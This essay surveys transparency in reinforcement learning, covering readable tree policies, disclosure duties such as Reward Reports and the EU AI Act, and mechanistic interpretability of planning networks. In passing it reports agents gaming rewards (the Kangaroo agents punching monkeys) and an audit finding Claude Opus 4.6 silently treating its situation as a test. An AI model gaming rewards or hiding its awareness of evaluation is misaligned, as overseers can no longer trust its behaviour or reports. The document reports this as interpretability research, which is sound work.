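MWR gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. The rule therefore tends to choose MWR when many operations of similar length are waiting. A reader could learn far less from a network's weights, but this explanation covers only two of the five variables. Lipton also cautions against reading too much into weights like the rule's, because adding or removing another variable can change their sign. The weight of −1.84 shows exactly how the program uses ST, but it is weaker evidence that variable durations are in themselves a reason to avoid MWR. *Scheduling That Speaks*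 offers an optional language model to explain the program, and leaves tests with human readers to future work.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoBots, agents whose policies people can read. A model with a concept bottleneck must express its input in human-named concepts before it makes a decision. SCoBots start with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties. Fixed functions then compute relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER turns that network into a decision tree.

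In Pong, a player should move the paddle to meet the ball. The tree instead based its move on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay. The vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%, so following the opponent's paddle worked nearly as well as tracking the ball.

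They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary agents that had learned from pixels. Saliency maps of the pixel agents had not exposed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem sensible things for a player to track. The tree showed how the SCoBot used the opponent's position, which suggested the test. The test then revealed the same weakness in the pixel agents, which are separate models that the tree does not describe.

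Because the concepts were named, the researchers could also fix the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In *Kangaroo*, where a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earned more points. When the researchers added a reward for approaching the joey, the agent completed the level.

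With such guidance, SCoBots had higher average scores than the pixel agents in seven of nine Atari games. They scored 17.5 against 16.4 in *Pong*, but 69.0 against 90.3 in *Boxing*, one of the two exceptions. The comparison favours the SCoBots in several ways. People chose their concepts and, in some games, added rewards, while software read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. The pixel agents were also weak in the version of the games that the comparison used. In *Kangaroo*, they averaged 790 points against 4,050 for the guided SCoBots, but they had averaged 13,297 in an older version. The result supports a limited form of Rudin's premise, that readable policies can score as well as opaque ones once someone has supplied good features.

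Tree-based agents depend more on relations, such as distance, than neural agents do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations, the tree-based agents got worse in six of the nine games and the neural agents in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree has to approximate it with many separate tests, as in the corridor example with its ten leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this problem by letting each test combine several features, and it reports trees that match the original networks and that people can edit.

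### How close the scores are

The pruning study by Ringer and Tokic compares networks with trees that imitate them across ten tasks. The table gives average rewards for five of these tasks, before pruning.

| Task | Network | Tree with up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (propel a jointed body) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
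| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D (walk upright) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the first two tasks the tree loses little or no reward, and in LunarLander it does better than the network, possibly because the network had overfitted. The running and walking trees, though, earn only about half the reward of their networks. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is the likely cause. This fits an earlier result by Bastani and colleagues, whose tree came within 5% of a network on a version of the running task (4,014 against 4,189) but had 9,757 nodes. So for some tasks there is still the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth, between a small tree that performs poorly and a large one that nobody can understand.

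It is harder to measure how small a policy must be for a person to read it. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists measuring interpretability without user studies among the field's open questions. Proposed substitutes include the time a computer takes to run the policy and the policy's size. According to Ringer and Tokic, a 2025 benchmark by Kohler's group treats trees and small networks as equally valid candidates, which fits Lipton's warning about model types. Ringer and Tokic consider only trees and measure their size by counting leaves.

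Lipton points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its first test to a leaf, so there may be two kinds of simulatability. Of the two substitutes, running time is closer to the path's length, and the number of leaves measures the size of the whole tree. Neither measures whether the tests mean anything to a reader, since a tree that tests "battery" and one that tests "feature 7" can have the same number of leaves and the same running time.

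### Trees that are readable only in name

VIPER's perfect Pong tree has 769 nodes, of which 385 are leaves. Arguably, nobody can read such a policy the way they can read the recharging rule. Even apart from size, being a tree does not make a policy transparent. Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that every ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree, so if being a tree were enough, every such network would already be transparent. If the corridor network used ReLU units, a path through its tree could involve 128 tests, one for each hidden unit, and half of them would be on weighted sums of other units' results.

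Published figures can make a policy look easier to read than it is. *ReShap* (2026) fits trees to agents that play Atari games. It prints the trees cut to a depth of three to keep them readable, but reports scores for the full trees. The Atari trees test features named F1 to F16, which a neural network extracted from the screen, so even a printed tree with eight leaves would be simulatable but not decomposable. The paper's tree for a moon-landing task is more decomposable because it tests quantities such as position, speed and angle.

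Pruning a decision tree makes it easier to read, but its effect on reward is uneven. When Ringer and Tokic cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 in the moon-landing task, the reward was higher at 32 leaves (206.4) than at 116 (137.9), with large variation between episodes. Their method removes the branches that the agent uses least, then checks the reward, because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash.

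Large trees still have two advantages over networks. The perfect Pong tree is at most 16 tests deep, so a person can follow any single decision if the features have names. The path they follow is both a local explanation and the actual computation, though it doesn't show the whole policy. Software can also check a tree for errors far more easily, which was the main purpose of VIPER. For the Pong tree, checking how much the input could change before the action changed took under 3 seconds per state. A leading tool for networks, run on a comparable network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

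Bastani and colleagues combined both advantages on a simplified Pong, using a 31-node tree that had played perfectly in 50 test games. A program searched for any starting position from which the tree could lose and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers traced the failure by hand to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree. To do this, they needed to understand only the faulty part of the tree. The program then proved that the repaired policy never loses.

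## Transparency as disclosure about the system

Anyone can check the corridor robot's recharging rule in their head, but the rule doesn't show what penalty the designer set for a flat battery, how the engineers tested the robot, or whether anyone has changed the robot since. Many researchers and regulators use "transparency" to mean access to such information about how people built, trained and used a system. Interpretability is then separate, and means understanding what the model does. On this view, a manufacturer could make the corridor network transparent without making its 4,482 parameters any easier to understand.

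### A method that its designer can describe

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, treat transparency, interpretability and explainability as separate elements. Roughly, transparency concerns the method, interpretability concerns the model together with data, and explainability brings in people as well. They call a method transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how it gets parameters from training data and outputs from new data. They split this into three parts, which give mixed results for the corridor network:

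- Model transparency concerns the overall structure. The network has it, because an engineer can write the whole calculation down as a formula.
- Design transparency concerns the reasons for individual choices. An engineer who used 64 units per layer because the software library does so by default has no reason to give.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns how training arrives at a particular solution. The engineer can write down the training procedure, but settings such as the learning rate usually come from trial and error, and a second run would probably end with different weights.

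Roscher and colleagues describe their view as closely related to Lipton's, but it counts neural networks as transparent much more readily. The corridor network is too large to be simulatable in Lipton's sense, whereas Roscher and colleagues consider a structure transparent if someone can write it down in mathematical terms, even if nobody can follow it.

Roscher and colleagues treat following the calculation as part of interpretability, which they define as presenting some of a model's properties in terms a person can understand. A saliency map does this when it marks battery and distance as important. They do not count the map as an explanation, because explanations also need knowledge of the subject and a purpose. In the corridor, someone would have to add where the charger is. Roscher and colleagues conclude that algorithms alone usually cannot produce explanations.

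Their definition of transparency requires only that the designer be able to describe the method. If a manufacturer's engineers can justify every choice, its method is transparent even if the manufacturer tells nobody. Disclosure also requires someone to receive the information, and how much it helps depends on why the system was opaque to that person.

### Three obstacles and what disclosure does about them

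*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way people reason. The table applies these sources to the corridor robot.

| Source of opacity | In the corridor | What disclosure does |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The manufacturer has not revealed the reward | Removes the obstacle |
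| Lack of technical literacy | The operator has the training code but cannot read it | Helps if someone writes for the operator, or if an expert reads the code on their behalf |
| Complexity | An engineer has every parameter and still cannot tell why the robot turns left | Leaves the obstacle in place, but gives the engineer something to study |

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and considers only opacity that troubles skilled people with full access to a system. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider are an example. Their equipment detects 600 million particle collisions a second and keeps about 100. Some have considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, but they could not then reconstruct why the system discarded the rest.

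Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that people might want about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the other two.

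Records are most useful for run transparency. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the data. Nobody could find this fault by reading the code, because the code is correct. Similarly, if a faulty sensor on the corridor robot reports 2 units of charge when the battery holds 8, the robot will make a needless trip to the charger. The policy responded correctly to the reading, so an engineer can find the fault only by comparing the logged reading with the true charge.

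Structural transparency takes more work than publishing code. Cosmologists had access to two popular software packages, CLASS and CAMB, but did not know about certain coding errors until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey had a reason to run the same model in both and compare the results.

In discussing functional transparency, Creel notes that machine learning involves both the algorithm that does the learning and the algorithm that the system learns. The corridor robot's manufacturer can disclose that it trained the network with PPO, but it cannot disclose the learned algorithm in any useful form if its own engineers do not know it.

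### What standards and laws ask for

Standards bodies also use "transparency" to mean disclosure. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word for what information about a system is available to people, and covers explainability and interpretability separately. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, applies it to organisations as well as systems. Lipton's sense of the word would not fit organisations, because a person cannot mentally simulate one.

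The EU's AI Act combines disclosure with understanding. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the warehouse that bought the corridor robot. The provider, which developed the system, must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

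- the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and known risks
- measures for human oversight, including technical help with interpreting outputs
- any changes to the system that the provider planned before its first official assessment
- maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs

A clear display and a good manual might meet this standard even if nobody understood the corridor network. Providers have to supply information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". Publishing the network's parameters would not meet the standard, because the warehouse could not use them to interpret the robot's moves.

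The list fits reinforcement learning poorly in two places. It has no entry for the reward. The closest entry, the intended purpose, would be "deliver parcels" whether the penalty for a flat battery was −20 or 0. The entry for planned changes suits scheduled updates better than an agent that keeps learning, because the provider cannot list in advance everything the agent will learn.

Other parts of the Act require disclosure to other audiences. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter on EU disclosure duties, notes that Article 49 requires providers to register high-risk systems in a public database and Article 50 requires companies to tell people about certain uses of AI, for example by informing them that they are dealing with a machine.

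Article 13 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. A provider that has already put a type and model on the market by the relevant date can keep selling it under the old rules until the design changes significantly.

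Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. No harmonised standard therefore exists yet for how much transparency is "sufficient".

Article 13 may not apply to the corridor robot at all. The 2026 regulation removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover only high-risk AI, such as AI used as a safety component. According to the regulation's preamble, AI meant solely for automation or efficient service does not have a safety function. A program that only decides when to recharge probably belongs in that group.

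California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies "transparency" to the conduct of AI companies. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the California law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days. A developer could comply fully without anyone understanding how its models reach their outputs.

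### Reports about the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a disclosure document built around the objective. Developers already publish model cards, which briefly describe a trained model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that these treat the system as static and leave out why the designers chose to use learning, what they expected from it, and what evidence would prove them wrong. A series of model cards would not fix this, because each one describes the model and not the designers' assumptions.

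Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that designers should track. Control feedback runs from the situation to the action, as when the corridor robot reads its battery and turns left. Behaviour feedback runs from experience to the policy, as when engineers retrain the robot on its logged trips. Exogenous feedback occurs when the surroundings adapt to the system. For example, warehouse staff might notice that the robot is quickest when a parcel lies near the charger and start leaving parcels there. Gilbert and colleagues think designers cannot avoid exogenous feedback in practice, because no reward function covers everything a system affects.

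A Reward Report has six sections, and most of their fields concern five matters.

**Objective.** Designers describe the goal in plain words, list the measures that make up the reward, and give the source of each one. If the reward adds several terms together, they explain how they weighted them.

**Rejected alternatives.** Designers justify their use of learning by comparing it with options such as a fixed model or a handwritten policy. They also report other algorithms they tried and, where they can, how the agent would behave with a different specification. For the corridor robot, an honest entry would acknowledge that the designers could have used the one-line rule instead. Rudin wants developers to look for a readable model before they use a black box, and this field would show whether they had.

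**Feedback.** Designers state which effects of the agent's actions the reward accounts for and which they left out. They also describe how they collect data, how often they retrain, and whether the data could be skewed.

For oversight, designers name the measures they watch but do not reward, such as differences in performance between groups of people. They list known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that nobody intended, and explain how people can contest a decision. They also have to assess how transparent the policy is, by which Gilbert and colleagues mean whether people can understand decisions through meaningful intermediate quantities. This field of the disclosure template therefore uses "transparent" in a sense close to "readable".

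**Updates after deployment.** Designers schedule reviews of the report and name events that would force an earlier review. They keep a changelog of what they changed, when and why. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference between their proposal and other documentation.

Here is a short report for the corridor robot, with invented details where the example has so far had none.

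| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver parcels without running out of charge |
| Reward | 10 for a delivery, −20 for a step on an empty battery, discount factor 0.9 |
| Why learning | The team hopes to use the same method in larger buildings. In this corridor, a one-line rule would work as well. |
| Alternative reward | With a penalty of 0, the best moves are the same wherever the robot can still deliver |
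| Behaviour feedback | The team retrains the network on logged trips every three months |
| Effects outside the reward | Battery wear; staff moving parcels closer to the charger |
| Oversight measures | Needless recharges; how often operators turn the robot round |
| Known failure | If a step uses more than 1 unit, the robot can set off with too little charge |
| Transparency of the policy | Low. The network has no intermediate quantity that the team can interpret. |
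| Recourse | Operators can stop the robot and report a bad decision to the team |
| Evaluation | All 55 combinations of battery and distance in simulation. The network departs from the one-line rule in 2. |
| Events that force a review | Any stranding, or average use above 1 unit per step |
| Changelog | Version 2, 1 July: worn batteries now use 2 units per step. After retraining, the robot recharges if its charge is below twice the distance. |

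The reward entries would be useful even if the policy were readable, since different penalties can lead to the same rule.

This report would be most useful to an auditor, since it gives the rewards and the date and reason for each new version. It would be of little use to an operator who has a few seconds to decide whether to intervene.

Gilbert and colleagues also prepared a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, after corresponding with its designers. They ask how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its operation. They offer their reports as worked examples, which are weaker evidence than a test of whether such reports improve designers' decisions.

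### What developers of language models disclose

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with rewards based on human ratings of the answers. No index measures how much of a Reward Report these developers publish. The closest substitute is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 companies, awarding one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company discloses.

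The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, so the scores describe models from 2025. They also predate SB 53's entry into force.

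Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to the index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also cooperated less, with the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report falling from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some also withdrew information they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

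Several indicators overlap with a Reward Report. Companies earn points for listing all the stages of training, describing the learning objective of each stage, keeping a change log, and summarising user feedback. They can also earn the point for objectives by clearly describing what a training stage did to the model. A company could arguably do so by writing that it used human ratings to make answers more helpful, without revealing how it weighed helpfulness against safety. None of the 100 indicators covers rejected alternatives.

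The index also separates disclosure from access to the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26 out of 100. Open weights count for one point, and an outsider who has them still lacks most of the information about how the company trained the model. On average, companies that release weights do score higher than those that don't. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

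### Seeing without knowing

Disclosure can also fail to help readers understand a system. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue this in *Seeing without knowing*, which sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They object to the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. The corridor network's published parameters are a simple example, because readers can see them without knowing how the network works. Someone could also know everything about the robot and still be unable to govern it, because the manufacturer has given them no way to contest its decisions.

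The transparency index provides some evidence for the objection. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score reflects memorization rather than ability.

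A complete Reward Report can have the same weakness. A truthful report on Delfosse and colleagues' *Pong* agent would have listed points as the reward and winning as the goal, but it would have left out the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle, which the designers discovered only by reading the tree.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that holding someone to account is different from understanding a network. Suppose the corridor robot runs out of charge in front of a fire door. According to the logs, the robot had been using more than 1 unit of charge per step since March. The team's own report lists this as an event that requires a review, but the changelog has no entry before the accident in June. An investigator can conclude that the team broke its own rule, whether the policy is a network, a decision tree or a line of code. Without the records, even a perfect understanding of the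 network would not show who knew about the battery and when.

This reply depends on honest and complete records, and the people who keep them may be the ones under investigation. Gilbert and colleagues have designers maintain the reports. For 6 of the 13 companies in the index, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. An outside body could reduce the problem by requiring logs that the developer cannot edit, or by checking a sample of entries against the system.

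Records are also less informative when everyone has followed the rules. If the team had reviewed the battery in March, retrained the network and passed every test, and the robot had still stopped at the fire door, the investigator would find no broken rule. They could replay the logged inputs and confirm that the network chose the fatal step. To find out why it did, and whether it would do so again in a different building, someone would have to work out what the network had learned.

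## Transparency as knowing the algorithm a network has learned

The investigator at the fire door can replay the network's inputs and use a saliency map to mark which of them mattered for the fatal step. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call a network transparent only when people know the algorithm it carries out on any input, not just why it gave one output.

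Two networks can make the same moves by different algorithms. Suppose one corridor network subtracts battery from distance and moves its robot left if the result is above zero. Another has learned a separate minimum charge for each of the five distances, and it treats anything farther away as a distance of 5. Both choose correctly in all 55 combinations of battery and distance, so no test in this corridor can distinguish them. They differ in a longer corridor, when a robot has 5 units of charge and the parcel is 6 steps away. The first network sends its robot to recharge. The second applies the minimum for a distance of 5 and sends its robot toward the parcel, but the battery runs out one step short. An engineer who knew both algorithms could have predicted both outcomes without running either network.

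### Pseudocode for a network

In a June 2018 blog post, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, called this goal "mechanistic transparency" (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). Filan wanted tools that turn a trained network into pseudocode, an outline of a program that developers can read without running the network. High-level commands such as "sort" or "detect cats" would keep expanding into further pseudocode until someone could work out the behaviour of each remaining piece with pen and paper within an hour.

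The pseudocode has to be faithful, meaning that its pieces combine to give the original network or something very close to it. Its commands also have to make sense to people. Filan gives the example of describing a 256-layer image classifier as "the first 128 layers, then the last 128 layers", which is faithful but doesn't explain anything.

The top line of the pseudocode for the first corridor network might be "if distance exceeds battery, go left", and the lines below it would show which units make the comparison. Unlike a surrogate, the pseudocode has to match the network's calculation as well as its moves. Filan would read the algorithm out of the existing network rather than replace the network, as Rudin would.

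One respondent to Filan tested the definition on examples. They suggested that a small decision tree and the sorting algorithm quicksort would be mechanistically transparent, while a large decision tree, or a person who shows their working in an exam, might be interpretable without being mechanistically transparent. Filan broadly agreed with these classifications but would not say whether all the examples counted as "interpretable", a word Filan thinks has very little specific meaning.

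The same reply describes a hypothetical chess game between a person and a program that searches through possible moves. When asked about a queen move, the person says they wanted to be more aggressive and will bring up the bishop next. The program can report only that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves, and that this one had the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the person's answer was better for finding mistakes in chess, and the program's was better for finding flaws in how the player thinks. The program's answer would also hold for other positions and was less likely to have been made up afterwards.

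Filan's later essay, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, argues that this kind of knowledge matters because developers need to find out whether a system could cause a catastrophe, or might try to, before deploying it. They cannot simulate every situation it will meet, partly because the system itself will change those situations, so explaining its outputs one at a time would come too late.

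### The two words in alignment writing

Other writers in the field pursue much the same goal without distinguishing transparency from interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) uses "transparency and interpretability" as a single phrase. As Hubinger understands him, Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, believes that people could turn a network back into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Hubinger's later "tech tree" of transparency and interpretability problems ranks them by difficulty, without assigning some to transparency and others to interpretability.

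This research is now usually called "mechanistic interpretability", which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines as reverse-engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand. That is close to what Filan called mechanistic transparency. Filan later acknowledged that conversations with Olah had probably influenced the proposal.

In one forum discussion, a participant tried to distinguish transparency from interpretability. The thread had begun with a contrast between "real interpretability", which means understanding a model from top to bottom, and "ersatz interpretability", which means collecting clues, such as the Go program AlphaGo's running estimate of whether it would win. The participant suggested that people could know what every neuron in a network does, which they called "radical transparency", and still find the whole network to be gibberish. A newcomer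 asked how the two terms differed and whether everyone agreed on the difference. The participant replied that the terms were probably interchangeable and that their own usage might have been wrong.

They gave up the vocabulary too easily, because the distinction is sound. Suppose an engineer finds out what makes each of the corridor network's 128 hidden units respond. For example, one is active when the battery is above 3, and another when the parcel is near. The engineer now has 128 descriptions, which is most of what Lipton calls decomposability, but no rule for when the robot turns left. To find that rule, they would have to work out how the units combine. Filan's definition requires this step, so a network would not meet it if we understood only the individual units.

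### The cost of an account

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, doubted that the pseudocode would be readable. Programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's, and Dai had once rewritten an entire algorithm to remove a bug he could not find. He expected a very capable network, trained only for performance, to contain so many interacting modules that no team could follow them. Filan hoped to avoid this by rewarding simple, modular structure during training.

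In the longest reply to *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, a critic compares neural networks to laptops. People designed laptops to be understandable and wrote good teaching materials about them, yet despite years of training in computer science, the critic did not understand how a laptop works at a mechanistic level. Nobody designs a neural network to be understood. The critic estimated that human effort already made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understood mechanistically. The critic expected this effort to grow faster than model size, but even if it grew only in proportion, an understood system would cost about a hundred times as much as an opaque one.

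Filan replied that nobody knew how hard the task was, since few people had tried it. Software can now do it automatically for very small networks. Researchers at MIT built a method that turned recurrent networks into Python code on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Filan also expected planning to be easier to recover than image recognition, because planning is more likely to involve crisp algorithms. If so, reinforcement learning agents should be good candidates for this kind of transparency.

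### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network called DRC to play it by trial and error. They gave it no search procedure and no model of the game. Yet it solved more levels when they let it run for a few extra steps before its first move, which suggested that it used the time to plan.

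Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plans themselves in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their network has three layers, each of which keeps a grid the size of the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all the layers three times before each move.

The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. One probe uses the 32 numbers for a single square to predict whether the agent will step onto that square later in the level and, if so, from which of four directions. It has five possible answers, so it needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, plus a constant for each answer. A probe this small has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself, so if it predicts well, the network has probably computed the answer already. A second probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next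 push a box off the square. Both probes predicted better than probes that read the board directly. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the plans read by the probes became more accurate over the 15 additional updates.

A probe can detect information that a network contains but never uses. To test whether the network used the plans their probe detected, Bush and colleagues inserted false ones. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then used the probe's weights to add activity representing "never step here" along the short route and "step here next" at the start of the long one. The agent often took the long route. Bush and colleagues did the same with routes for boxes.

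The Sokoban agent has an internal record of the push it is going to make, and changing the record changes what it does now. "It went left in order to push that box up" can therefore be a statement about the present cause of the move. This kind of explanation was not available for the corridor robot because, as far as anyone knew, its network held nothing that stood for the delivery. "It went left in order to deliver" could only be a statement about the robot's training or a forecast of what it would do.

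From the way the plans grew, Bush and colleagues concluded that the network does something similar to bidirectional search. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and it works on several at once. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the weights of a DRC network produce this behaviour:

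1. For each square, particular channels (the same numbered slot across the whole grid) stand for moves in particular directions. Together they hold the plan.
2. Groups of weights copy a planned move to the neighbouring square, which lengthens the route forward or backward.
3. The strength of the activity works like an estimate of how good a route is. It settles which of two competing routes survives and when the network backs out of a dead end.

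Unlike a textbook search program, which would keep one description of the whole board, the network handles each box separately, and each of its layers has its own plan and value estimate.

This is a much fuller account than a saliency map could give, and it supports Filan's guess about planning. It still falls short of Filan's standard, which requires pseudocode that reproduces the network, because Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial. The network is also small, at about 1.29 million parameters, and its grids line up with the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan about a given square.

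Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Results like these therefore need careful interpretation. The Sokoban result is less open to this doubt because Bush and colleagues followed the agent through training and found that the plans appeared at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. We would not expect an artefact of the method to follow that timing.

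### Chess and mazes

Researchers have recovered less of the algorithm learned by a larger agent, Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that interfering with the network's activity on the square of a future move could damage its choice of the current move unusually badly. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results apply to positions in which Leela identifies a single best line of play. The study shows that the network looks ahead in such positions, but not how it chooses which lines to consider or how much of its ordinary play depends on looking ahead.

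In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the goals of a simulated mouse that had learned to reach cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and by changing the values in those channels they could sometimes draw the mouse towards other places. They had found a mechanism behind one of the mouse's goals, but had not explained how it chose between them.

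*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) recommends methods of this kind because they work on existing agents. Readable substitutes, such as the trees that VIPER extracts, are hard to scale to complex agents. The paper classes the recommended methods as post-hoc. Lipton treats post-hoc interpretability as the alternative to transparency, but researchers use these methods to learn how the model itself computes.

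### Whether a full account is attainable

The laptop objection has become more widely accepted at the large laboratories. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and other work is more urgent, such as finding out why models have misbehaved and catching problems that no longer show in their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

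*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating a network's internal activity into text. The method trains one language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description, and it rewards both according to how accurate the reconstruction is. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. In the forum discussion's terms, this is a very good clue for an auditor, but it doesn't show what algorithm the model ran.

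Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire draws nearly the opposite conclusion about full accounts of the algorithm a network has learned. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have fewer neurons than concepts. A famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If so, researchers cannot study the neurons directly and must first train a second model to separate the concepts.

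Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). After Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job.

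Two critics in the news report were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because the 90% refers to neurons with one describable job, while a model's workings also include what its neurons do together.

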